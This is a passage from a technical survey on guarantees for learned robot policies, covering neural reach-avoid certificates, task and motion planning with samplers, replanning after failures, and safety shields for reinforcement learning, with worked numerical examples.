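Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for the same certificates. Condition 4 makes V fall by a fixed amount on average, and they show that it then also falls by at least a fixed percentage, so that the expected next value is at most γV for some γ below 1. They combine this with the fact that the agent needs time to reach an unsafe state. If no step is longer than Δ, V can rise by at most L_V Δ per step. To climb from 1 to a threshold λ, it needs at least N = (λ − 1)/(L_V Δ) steps, rounded down. The extra shrinkage over those N steps gives

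probability of success ≥ 1 − γ^N / λ,

where the earlier bound was 1 − 1/λ. With γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1, a threshold of 100 proves a success probability of about 99.87% instead of 99%.

Such a difference would matter for long plans. For a ten-step plan to succeed with probability 0.95, V has to reach about 196 in the unsafe states of each step under the earlier bound, but only 60 under the new one with the same γ, L_V and Δ.

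These figures are too optimistic for the nine rooms, however. With a slope of at most 5, V can climb from 1 to 100 only if the unsafe states are at least about 20 units from the start, but no two points in the building are more than 6 units apart, measured along the walls. In general, N cannot exceed the number of full-length steps between the start region and the nearest unsafe state. With a wall 0.4 units away and steps of 0.1, N is at most 4 and γ^N is about 0.96, so the bound on the probability of failure falls only from 5% to 4.8%.

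*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces the slope itself. Proving a probability of 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 in the start region to a million in unsafe states. A steep V has a large Lipschitz constant, which makes K large and requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. This makes the condition on the expected decrease somewhat harder to meet, but in their tests the benefit of the gentler slope outweighed this difficulty. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

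On four two-dimensional tasks, including the three from 2022, they certified a success probability of at least 99.9999% in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Their own version of the earlier method certified at most 99.9% on the easiest task and failed to certify even 80% on a harder layout of that task. If each step of a ten-step plan had a bound of 99.9999%, the whole plan would have a bound of 99.999%, so for tasks this small, the way failures accumulate along a plan need no longer be an obstacle.

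### What the proof requires

All these proofs concern a mathematical model, so they apply to a physical robot only as far as the model is accurate. The designer has to supply the function that computes the next state, its Lipschitz constant, and the probability distribution of the noise. The noise must be bounded or consist of independent components. A later change in the dynamics, of the kind *VeRecycle* addresses, can invalidate the certificate.

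The dynamics must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the state or action never makes the next state jump. Picking up a key violates this if "key held" is part of the state, because the outcome changes abruptly at the edge of the gripper's reach. The nine-room model avoids a similar problem by treating walls as forbidden areas, so its dynamics don't have to include collisions.

The policy must be a continuous function from the current state to an action, without memory or random choices. This rules out Baheri and Alm's decision transformer unless the designer includes its input history in the state, which would add many dimensions. A policy that acts on camera images would need a formula for how each image depends on the state.

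Extra dimensions require much more computation because the number of grid points grows exponentially. For a space 3 units wide in every direction and τ = 0.001, a uniform grid needs 9 million points in two dimensions, 91 billion in three and 1.3 quadrillion in four. Badings and colleagues reduce the number by refining the grid only where a check fails narrowly. They certified 99.9999% for one three-dimensional task and 99.99% for another. In preliminary tests with four dimensions, they certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for five of ten random seeds. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, not counting the objects it handles.

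Other exact methods have the same problem. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster checker that runs on graphics processors and divides the state space step by step, but the computation it needs still grows rapidly with dimension. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact checks also become difficult for deeper networks.

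### Larger systems and unknown dynamics

Recent work reaches higher dimensions by proving something weaker or by assuming more about the system. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original guarantee. It covers known systems that move in continuous time under random disturbances. For each grid cell, the program computes the worst possible violation of the conditions, and the training loss is the weighted sum of these violations. Once the loss is zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the largest violations and later merges neighbouring cells again. The method can train the policy and the certificate together, and it works in up to five dimensions.

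For systems with at least ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues train the certificate on sampled states instead of a grid. This gives a PAC bound. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that is small under the sampling distribution. The share of runs that fail could still be much larger than the share of states in that region. If the region contained 0.1% of the sampled volume and lay across a doorway, every run might pass through it. The original proof applies in full only if the conditions also hold there.

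Another way to handle many dimensions is to divide the system. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each robot or vehicle in a group its own certificate, which accounts for only the neighbours that currently affect it. They can then reuse policies and certificates in other groups with the same structure. They test this on teams of robots and convoys of vehicles.

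When a system's dynamics are unknown, a program has to learn about them from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, in a system with three state variables. A solver for formulas over real numbers confirmed that the conditions for stability hold throughout a given region.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, reach by far the highest dimension, 13,659, for a network of oscillators with the layout of a power grid. Their program queries a simulator and doesn't need the system's equations. The oscillator problem took 787 seconds on average and 13,666 samples. On a smaller problem, a model of interacting populations, two rival methods succeeded in two dimensions but did not finish within 12 hours in three. The new method handled 100 dimensions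 in about 10 seconds with 107 samples.

The method avoids the exponential growth in computation by assuming that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. On a road network, for example, more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. Raising a variable in an unsafe state must also never make the state safe. If V is monotone too, its highest value in a grid cell is at the top corner and its lowest is at the bottom corner, both before and after a step. Checking these two corners is therefore enough to check the whole cell, and a few large cells may be enough even in thousands of dimensions.

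| Method | What the designer must supply | What the program proves | Largest state dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Dynamics and noise | Reaches the target safely with a stated probability | 2 |
| Badings and colleagues | Dynamics and noise | The same | 3, or 4 in half of the preliminary runs |
| Kong and colleagues, with a grid | Dynamics and noise | The same | 5 |
| Kong and colleagues, with samples | Dynamics and noise | The conditions hold outside a small region | At least 10 |
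| Alavi and colleagues | A simulator of a monotone system | Never enters an unsafe state | 13,659 |

The result for 13,659 dimensions covers only safety, but a plan also needs each step to reach its target. The framework assigns no probabilities to the noise, so safety has to hold against every possible disturbance. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the unsafe set must still have the right shape. The walls of the nine rooms don't have that shape, because an agent that moves far enough in one direction passes from a wall back onto safe floor.

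## Robot planners that search or plan again when a step fails

A certificate proves that a policy will complete its step with at least a stated probability. Many robot planners are instead designed on the assumption that some steps, and even some whole plans, will fail, and they look for an alternative when one does. A program can do this before the robot moves by trying candidate plans in a simulator, where any mistake can be undone. It can also plan again after the robot has moved, starting from wherever the robot has ended up, but a robot often can't undo its mistakes.

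### Filling in a symbolic plan with numbers

An operator such as "pick up the block" does not specify where the robot stands, how it holds the block or which path its arm takes. Task and motion planning means choosing the operators and these continuous values together. *PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) adds streams to PDDL, a standard language for writing planning operators. A stream pairs a procedure that returns candidate values one at a time with a declaration of the facts that hold for every value it returns. In the paper's robot examples, separate streams propose grasps, resting positions for a block, arm configurations and paths, and another stream tests for collisions.

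To move a block into a target region, the program goes through these steps:

1. It creates a placeholder for every value it doesn't have yet, such as "some grasp", and assumes for now that the streams will find real values.
2. An ordinary symbolic planner uses the placeholders to find a plan: move, pick, move, place.
3. The program calls only the streams that this plan needs. It asks for a grasp and a resting position, then for arm configurations that fit them, and then for paths between the configurations.
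4. If every stream returns a value, the program substitutes the values for the placeholders and returns the plan. If a stream fails, for instance because the arm can't reach the block with the proposed grasp, the program samples other values or looks for another plan.

When the sampled values don't work, the program may need to keep sampling or find a different plan. If a robot has to pack several blocks into a small area, the first symbolic plan is correct, but most of the sampled positions lead to collisions, so the program should keep sampling. If a red block obstructs every grasp of a blue one, no values will make the plan work, and the program has to find one that moves the red block first. The best of the algorithms that Garrett and colleagues tested divides its time equally between sampling and searching for plans.

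Garrett and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether such a problem has a solution, because a stream can run an arbitrary computer program. They also prove that their own algorithms find a solution whenever one exists, although they may run forever when none does. Any solution uses finitely many values, so the streams eventually produce all of them, and a complete symbolic planner then finds a plan. The theorem applies only to solutions made of values that the streams can produce. If a stream never produces grasps from the side, a task that requires one counts as having no solution.

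The same researchers' *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018) gives two conditions for the guarantee to cover the physical task. Each sampler must be dense, meaning its values eventually come arbitrarily close to every permitted value. The task must also be robustly feasible, meaning roughly that some solution still works after small changes to its values. If a block fits into a gap in exactly one position, a random sampler will almost surely never propose that position. When both conditions hold, the algorithms find a plan in finite time with probability 1.

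Both results are about finding a plan. Whether the plan works depends on whether the facts that the streams declare are true. If a neural network proposes grasps and the designer declares them all stable, one unstable grasp is enough to make a valid plan fail. In the tests on a physical robot, the robot observed the scene, computed a plan and carried it out without further feedback, so the search could not respond to errors during execution.

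### When a neural network proposes the values

Samples are quick to generate but often slow to test in simulation, so a sampler that proposes mostly good values saves a lot of time. In *Embodied Lifelong Learning for Task and Motion Planning* (2023), Mendez-Mendez, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give the example of a robot that has to push a block upward. The robot can reach the block from any side, but it can push it upward only from below. They train samplers on values from plans that succeeded as a whole, so the samplers learn to propose positions below the block. Their samplers are diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into samples resembling their training data. *DiMSam* (2023) also uses diffusion models as samplers.

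A sampler trained on past successes can miss solutions of a new kind. If every cup in the training data stood on an open table, a network may learn to propose only grasps from above. More samples from that network won't help with a cup on a low shelf that can only be grasped from the side. Many networks give every value at least a tiny probability, which is technically enough for density, but engineers often exclude the unlikely values. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Models for Bilevel Planning*, limit samples to one standard deviation from the network's mean to make their system more stable, and a second network rejects some of the remaining samples.

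Drawing a fixed share of the samples from a dense sampler restores the guarantee, because the combined samples are then dense too. Ichter, Harrison and Pavone (2017), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning*, do this for motion planning without symbolic operators. If a fraction λ of N samples comes from the learned sampler and the rest are uniform over the whole space, the usual theorems hold with (1 − λ)N in place of N, because the learned samples can't invalidate a solution that the uniform ones would have found.

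The guarantee still provides little assurance when the number of samples is limited. In tests with a simulated 12-dimensional spacecraft, mixtures with at least 75% learned samples kept failing on a few problems where the network had missed an important region. Ichter and colleagues chose an equal split. For example, suppose the workable grasps make up 1% of the space and the network never proposes them. The chance of missing them in 1,000 samples is about 0.7% with an equal split, but about 37% with 90% learned samples. If a plan needs three such values that work only in combination, and the program redraws all three on each attempt, the equal split takes about eight million attempts on average.

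### Backing up to another plan

Bilevel planning puts symbolic search in an outer loop and sampling in an inner loop. In an example from Chitnis and colleagues, a robot must place a red block inside a target region that a green block partly covers. The facts in the model don't record how much room is left, so the planner first returns a one-step plan. When sampling finds no position that fits, the outer search continues and returns a four-step plan that moves the green block away first.

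This approach assumes much less about the operators than Lifschitz's theorem does. Chitnis and colleagues assume only that each operator's description is correct for at least one state and action. They therefore don't need the downward refinement property, and some symbolic plans may have no working refinement.

*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* extends the method to learned policies. Each skill combines a symbolic operator, a network that proposes a precise target state, and a policy that tries to reach that target. The program simulates the policy until the operator's predicted facts hold or time runs out. After a failure, it tries another target, then backs up to earlier steps, and finally tries another symbolic plan. In one task, a robot has to press several buttons. The first plan is to press them by hand, which fails because some are out of reach. A later plan uses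 a stick, and although the first grasp leads to a collision, the next one works.

The simulator here is exact and the environment is deterministic, so any plan the program returns will reach the goal when the robot carries it out. This guarantee comes from running the actual policies in advance, and it proves nothing about how they behave in other states. The program isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because it abandons each symbolic plan after a fixed number of samples. With 1,000 demonstrations, it solved between 98% and 99.4% of test tasks in three environments and 83.6% in the button environment, where many symbolic plans are impossible and the search sometimes ran out of time. A network that imitated the same demonstrations without planning solved between 0.2% and 23.8%.

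Chitnis and colleagues' earlier system predicts outcomes with a learned model, so its plans are only as reliable as that model. It solved 79.6% to 90.4% of the hard tasks, depending on the environment, with a three-second limit per task. The lowest rate was in block stacking, the one environment where every symbolic plan has a refinement, so the failures there must have causes other than unrefinable plans, such as prediction errors or the time limit.

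### BISON: rules in place of a plan

A robot that runs into trouble while moving can't go back to an earlier state as a simulation can, so it has to choose a new operator from its present state. BISON, presented in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), makes this choice at every time step using a fixed list of rules.

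A designer supplies the operators, and the program extracts the rules from demonstrations by goal regression, which works backwards from the goal. For each operator o in the demonstration, it computes

condition before o = (condition after o − add(o)) ∪ pre(o),

provided that o deletes nothing in the condition after it. Suppose a robot moves to a shelf, picks up a cup, moves to a table and puts the cup down. The goal is "cup on table". The last operator adds this fact and requires the robot to be at the table holding the cup, which gives the first rule. Repeating the calculation for the earlier operators gives three more:

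| Priority | Condition | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot holds the cup and is at the table | Put the cup down |
| 2 | Robot holds the cup and is elsewhere | Move to the table |
| 3 | Gripper is free and robot is beside the cup | Pick up the cup |
| 4 | Gripper is free and robot is away from the cup | Move to the cup |

The program then replaces the particular cup, shelf and table with variables, so the rules apply to other objects and places. During a run, BISON selects the first rule whose condition holds, and a small neural network, trained to imitate the demonstrations, carries out the operator. If the cup falls on the way to the table, BISON selects rule 3 or 4 again without searching.

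The conditions refer to symbolic facts, which come from a labelling function, another name for the abstraction map φ. This function divides each demonstration into operators during training, determines which rule applies during a run, and supplies part of the network's input. Chen and colleagues assume it is given. They note that others have methods for learning such functions, but the function in their own experiments receives a processed description of the objects rather than camera images.

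They prove that a finite set of demonstrations can produce rules for problems with any number of objects, if the agent can achieve the parts of the goal in any order and each part needs only a bounded number of rules. The theorem covers only the symbolic problem, and they say they have no guarantee for how the network generalizes.

The tests use a simulated robot arm in four kinds of environment. In Blocks, the robot places blocks on locations of the same colour. Factory adds new blocks as the robot works. In Colour, a platform gives each block a random colour before the robot can sort it, and in Gacha, a box produces blocks of random colours. Each kind has a second version in which blocks that have reached their goal may jump away again. Chen and colleagues trained on 200 demonstrations with three objects per environment and tested with one to ten objects. BISON's average success rate was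 0.79:

| Environment | Blocks stay in place | Blocks may jump away |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Factory | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Colour | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Gacha | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The rules can't account for the differences in success rate. Blocks and Factory have the same two rules, but their success rates range from 0.62 to 0.99. The two versions of Colour also share one set of rules, but the version that should be easier has the lower rate. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the network drifting into states that the demonstrations did not cover. When they tested only the rules, without execution, BISON solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute.

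In these tests, whether a planner reacted to surprises mattered more than how it reacted. In Factory with jumping blocks, two planners that computed a plan or a set of responses only once never succeeded. Versions that replanned when no operator applied succeeded in 59% and 51% of runs, close to BISON's 62%. BISON had a clearer advantage in Colour, and also in Gacha, where the replanning systems could not handle objects that were unknown at the start.

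Chen and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters. Such a model is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They also tested a version fine-tuned on 2,500 runs of simpler tasks with the same simulated arm. Neither version solved any of the benchmark tasks, although the fine-tuned one could place a single block when the block and its target lay in the area its training had covered. This is weak evidence against such models in general, because SmolVLA is small, had to interpret images while BISON received object positions, and had no training on these environments. A fairer comparison is with a network that received the same processed positions and demonstrations as BISON, but no symbolic facts. That network never succeeded in the basic Blocks environment. Adding the facts, without the operators,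 raised its success rate to 0.33.

### Revising the model after a failure

If BISON's network fails to pick up a block and no fact changes, the same rule applies again, and the robot keeps trying. The InK system, from *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead changes its symbolic model after a failure. If the neural policy can't reach the next intermediate goal, InK records the obstacle on its map, and its planner uses the D* algorithm to replan. The map then reflects what this particular policy can do, which is useful when, for example, a policy trained in an open maze has to move among walls.

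D* guarantees that the cost of the agent's route is at most on the order of √|V| times the best achievable cost, where |V| is the number of symbolic states. For 10,000 states, that is a factor of around 100. But D* ignores what the designer knows about where obstacles are likely to be. Suppose a corridor leads to the goal in 10 steps, but in three out of four possible buildings a wall blocks its end, and a detour takes 14 steps. D* tries the corridor first. If it is blocked, the agent walks 9 steps in, 9 back and 14 around, for a total of 32. The average over the four buildings is 26.5 steps, while taking the detour immediately always takes 14. The paper therefore adds a tree search that minimizes the average cost over all the buildings the agent still considers possible.

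A policy can fail by chance where no obstacle exists, so revising the model after a failure risks recording a false obstacle. BISON's persistence avoids this risk. If a policy crosses each of 20 open cells with probability 0.95 and the program records a wall after every failure, it would record at least one false wall in 64% of runs. In a building with a single route, that wall would make the goal appear unreachable. Requiring three failures in a row before recording a wall would reduce the 64% to about 0.25%, if the failures are independent.

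In *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Goal-Conditioned Continual Learning in Open World Environments*, Lorang, Goel and colleagues replace the policy instead. Their agent can store several policies for one operator and tries them in order of priority. If they all fail, it trains a new one by trial and error. The new policy may achieve the operator's original effects or reach another state from which the planner can continue. In the second case, the agent adds a new operator to its model. Lorang and colleagues leave open whether a failure came from a change in the world or a weakness in the agent.

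### What repeated attempts guarantee

Replanning does guarantee eventual success under two conditions. Failures must be reversible, so that after each one the agent can still reach the goal, and every attempt must succeed with probability at least p, for some fixed p above zero. The probability that the first k attempts all fail is then at most

(1 − p)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as k grows. With p = 0.3, ten attempts are enough in at least 97% of cases. The attempts don't have to be independent, as long as p is a lower bound whatever has happened before.

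A positive chance of success on every attempt does not guarantee eventual success without the fixed lower bound. If a gripper wears out so that successive attempts succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that the agent never succeeds is one half.

A dead end violates the reversibility condition. One of the environments in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* has a robot that pours coffee into cups, and a spill counts as failure of the whole task. Suppose each attempt to fill a cup succeeds with probability 0.90, misses harmlessly with probability 0.06 and causes a spill with probability 0.04. With unlimited attempts, the robot fills the cup with probability

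0.90 / (0.90 + 0.04) ≈ 0.957.

For three cups the figure is about 88%, compared with 73% if the robot has one attempt at each. Replanning recovers from all of the harmless misses but none of the spills. In the actual experiment the robot could avoid spills because the program simulated every pour first, and a simulated spill only used up a sample.

### Planning from a false state

Replanning can also fail when nothing irreversible has happened. In the two-room grid, suppose φ outputs HasKey although the key is still on the floor. When the agent can't open the door, it plans again. The planner receives {HasKey, DoorLocked} and returns OpenDoor, GoToGoal. This plan and every later one are valid, but none sends the agent back for the key, so each attempt has zero probability of success even though the key is still within reach.

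None of the systems described above would respond to this error in a way that helps much. Rules like BISON's would keep selecting OpenDoor. A program that revises its map, as InK does, would mark the door as impossible to open. Lorang and colleagues' agent would start training a new policy for OpenDoor, although the old one works whenever the agent has the key.

The opposite error makes the planner stop without a plan. If the agent holds the key but φ doesn't detect it, the symbolic state is {DoorLocked}. No operator applies in that state, so a complete planner reports that no plan exists, which is true only in its model.

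Chen and colleagues report no error rate for their labelling function, so their success rates don't show how BISON would perform with imperfect perception. Watson and colleagues' aircraft network misread dark images far more often than bright ones, which suggests that such error rates can vary greatly with conditions. Small errors also add up across a state. If a state contains 20 facts and φ reads each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, φ gets the whole state right only 82% of the time.

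Reading the state again corrects random errors but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a camera angle from which the key always appears to be in the gripper. Learning can make a systematic error worse. Lorang and colleagues' agent uses its detection function, their version of φ, to decide whether a new policy has achieved its goal. If that function outputs HasKey whenever the gripper covers the key, training will reward a policy for covering the key.

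One remedy is to treat a failed step as evidence that a fact the step depends on may be false. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it has the key, and OpenDoor fails 10% of the time with the key and always without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the key falls to 66% after one failure and, if failures with the key are independent, to 16% after two. At that point the agent should go back and look for the key. This method requires a probability for each fact, whereas BISON and InK plan from the facts they are given.

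## Safety filters around learned policies

Planning again cannot undo a collision or a fall into a pit. Some designers therefore add a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that could lead to a forbidden state. If the filter's model is right, the agent stays safe even with a poor or untrained policy.

### Why safety can survive a poor policy

A run breaks the rule "never enter the pit" through a specific action at a specific step, so a filter that blocks every such action in time prevents every violation. The proof is again by induction. The agent starts in a safe state, every safe state has at least one action that is certain to lead to another safe state, and the filter permits only such actions. The agent therefore stays in safe states whichever permitted action the policy selects.

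The requirement "reach the goal" is never violated at a particular moment. An agent that walks back and forth between two harmless cells never makes a move that a filter would block, because it could still turn towards the goal later. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of requirement a liveness property, meaning that no finite run can prove it violated.

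Adding a deadline turns reaching a goal from a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the goal within 12 steps" fails at a definite step, so a filter can enforce it in principle. But if the shortest route takes exactly 12 steps, the filter has to block every move that leaves a shortest route. It must then work out how to reach the goal, which was the policy's job.

### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

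Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute such a filter, which they call a shield, before the agent starts to learn. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The construction has five steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, and a program turns it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks whether the run has kept the rule. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.
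2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model contains no probabilities and omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is learning to reduce.
3. The program combines the two into a game. At each step the environment produces any observation that the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it breaks the rule.
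4. The program finds the winning region W, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It marks the forbidden states, then marks every state in which each action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states form W.
5. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a state in W.

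The shield for the tank blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace a blocked action with an allowed one. In the second arrangement, the policy may rank the actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one it allows. An agent trained this way may never learn to avoid blocked actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

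### What the model has to contain

The proof of correctness mainly requires that the model include every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can void the guarantee. This is because any run that departs from the model counts in the game as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on.

This premise is weaker than the one in Lifschitz's theorem. The designer needs a cautious description of single moves, but doesn't have to know what the policy achieves. Someone still has to show that the description leaves nothing out.

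The two-room grid shows the effect of an omission. Suppose the door is beside cell (5,2), with pits at (5,1) and (5,3). The agent picks up the key and opens the door by moving onto them, so every action is a move. In reality, a move sometimes slips and takes the agent one cell to the left or right of the direction it chose.

| Move from (5,2) | Result in a model without slips | Results in a model with slips |
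|---|---|---|
| East | Doorway | Doorway or either pit |
| West | (4,2) | (4,2) or either pit |
| North or south | A pit | A pit, the doorway or (4,2) |

A shield built from the first model lets the agent enter (5,2) because the agent can leave by moving east or west. If moves slip with probability 0.1, the agent falls into a pit on one in ten attempts to go through the door, even though the shield works as designed.

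In the second model, every move from (5,2) might end in a pit, so the cell is outside W and the shield blocks all moves that could lead there. Since (5,2) is the only cell that touches the door, no policy can complete OpenDoor while this shield is on. The agent can still fetch the key, and the three-step plan is still valid in the planner's model.

### Allowing some risk

A probabilistic shield could reopen the door. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in state s as

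risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of reaching a forbidden state from s′).

The shield allows an action if the action's risk is at most a threshold δ. Moving from (4,2) to (5,2) succeeds with probability 0.9, and leaving (5,2) carries a risk of 0.1, so the first move has a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The shield therefore blocks that move at a threshold of 0.05 and allows it at 0.1.

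The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action leads to a forbidden state with probability 0.1, a safe action never does, and the threshold for four steps is also 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could take only safe actions afterward. An agent that takes the risky action all four times reaches a forbidden state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

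Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a limit for whole runs when the agent knows its state. If every action has a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 9.5%. The theorem assumes that the agent always has an allowed action. When no action is allowed, Pranger and Könighofer's tool offers the least risky ones. This keeps the agent moving but loses the bound, because even the least risky action may be very likely to fail. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) presents a method that guarantees a limit on the probability of failure during both training and use by adding information to the agent's state. The method requires the safety-relevant dynamics to be known.

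Pranger and Könighofer tested their tool in a grid where the agent slips with probability 0.1 beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent away from the lava, and it violated the safety rule only a few times. Without a shield, the agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### How a shield changes a policy's success rate

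A planner may rely on success rates that an engineer measured without a shield. Those rates no longer apply once the shield is on, because blocking an action changes what the policy does next.

Suppose the grid's OpenDoor policy always heads for the door and succeeds in 90% of test runs without a shield. With the strict shield on, the policy chooses east at (4,2), but the shield replaces this with west, the only move it allows there. At (3,2) the policy chooses east again, which the shield permits. Apart from occasional slips, the agent moves between these two cells until time runs out. The planner then searches again from the same facts and returns OpenDoor, GoToGoal. The agent stays safe, but its success rate falls from 90% to zero.

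Test runs without the shield can bound how much the shield lowers the agent's success rate. The agent behaves identically with and without the shield until the shield first blocks an action, so, apart from sampling error, its success rate with the shield is at least the share of unshielded runs that succeeded without any action the shield would have blocked. If 950 of 1,000 runs succeeded and 40 of those contained such an action, the lower bound is 91%. In the grid, every successful run passes through (5,2), so the lower bound is zero.

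Testing a learned policy with the shield on directly measures how the two perform together. It also captures changes in where the policy stops, which may put the agent outside the entry set of its next policy. Contracts like those of Neary and colleagues remain usable if engineers measure them with the shield on.

Training with the shield on can reduce the loss of reward or even produce a gain. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid where wind displaced it with probability 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With shields that allowed a risk of 0.03 or 0.05 within 20 steps, it stayed slightly further from the walls, learned faster and earned more reward than it did without one. A shield that allowed no risk forced it onto the longest route, and its final reward was lower.

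The rule for replacing blocked actions can also affect what the agent learns. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, the agent found the optimal path only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) builds the safety constraints into each skill's policy, so the higher layer chooses among skills that already respect them.

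*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more drastic intervention, in which a monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller that brakes or hovers. Each of the planner's operators would need an additional outcome to represent a step that ended this way.

### Steering towards the goal

A filter can guarantee progress if it also pushes the policy towards the goal. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) computes which actions make progress and counts how often the agent misses a chance to take one. Each missed chance raises the weight of those actions by a fixed amount γ. If the policy gives the only progress action a probability of 0.01 and γ is 0.1, then after ten missed chances its weight is 1.01 against 0.99 for all other actions combined, so the agent has about an even chance of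 taking it next time. The weight keeps rising until the agent takes the action.

Anand and colleagues prove that an agent with the filter satisfies its task, either in every run or with probability 1, if it starts in a state from which this is possible. The guarantee holds even if the learned policy is poor, because the filter contains a strategy for reaching the goal. The method needs the environment's transition graph but not the transition probabilities.

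For safety, an approximate model must include every transition that might happen, but for progress it may include only those the agent can rely on. Anand and colleagues leave such models to future work. Their method could not help with the door between the pits, because no strategy there is both certain to be safe and able to reach the goal.

### HiSaRL: a shield inside a two-layer controller

*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) places a shield between a planner and a learned controller. The planner gives a cleaning robot a sequence of positions that avoids walls and cats, and the controller drives to each position in turn. The robot needs a shield because the controller may stray from the planned path.

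Their shield uses a Lyapunov function V, which should be 0 at the target position, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If V always falls, a robot that starts in the region where V is below some constant cannot leave it. The planner accepts only positions whose regions contain no obstacle, and neighbouring regions overlap. If the robot leaves its current region without entering the next one, the shield sends it back towards the previous position.

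Alshiekh and colleagues' shield works with any policy, but this one depends on the learned controller to drive the robot back. The function V is also a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues tested it only on samples, whereas CLAPS checks its certificates over the whole state space. Across five training runs, V violated its conditions on 0% to 0.3% of 200,000 test transitions. At the highest rate, a 300-step run would contain about one violation, though a single violation would not necessarily take the robot out of its region.

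Xiong and colleagues also added noise designed to push the robot off its path, on a course where straying more than 30 cm meant hitting a cat. The robot stayed within 15 cm of its path when they added noise only to the controller's inputs. When they also attacked the inputs of V, the first collision occurred with 4 cm of noise in 60% of steps. The shield was always on and only the attack varied, so these results don't show how much the shield contributed. Xiong and colleagues say their method has no verifiable guarantee, because they don't assume that the robot's dynamics are known.

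### Continuous systems

The tank and the grids have finitely many abstract states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) gives an absolute guarantee for this setting. Its method verifies in advance that the shield can produce an action satisfying the supplied safety requirements in every state. In a navigation test, the shield did not reduce the policy's success rate. The guarantee protects against real hazards only if the requirements describe them correctly.

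Methods that learn about the environment from data usually give probabilistic guarantees. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that keeps the next state inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − ε, given a suitable initial set. The risk of leaving the safe set accumulates from step to step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe at all times. Its method learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The bound holds only if the true dynamics are sufficiently regular.

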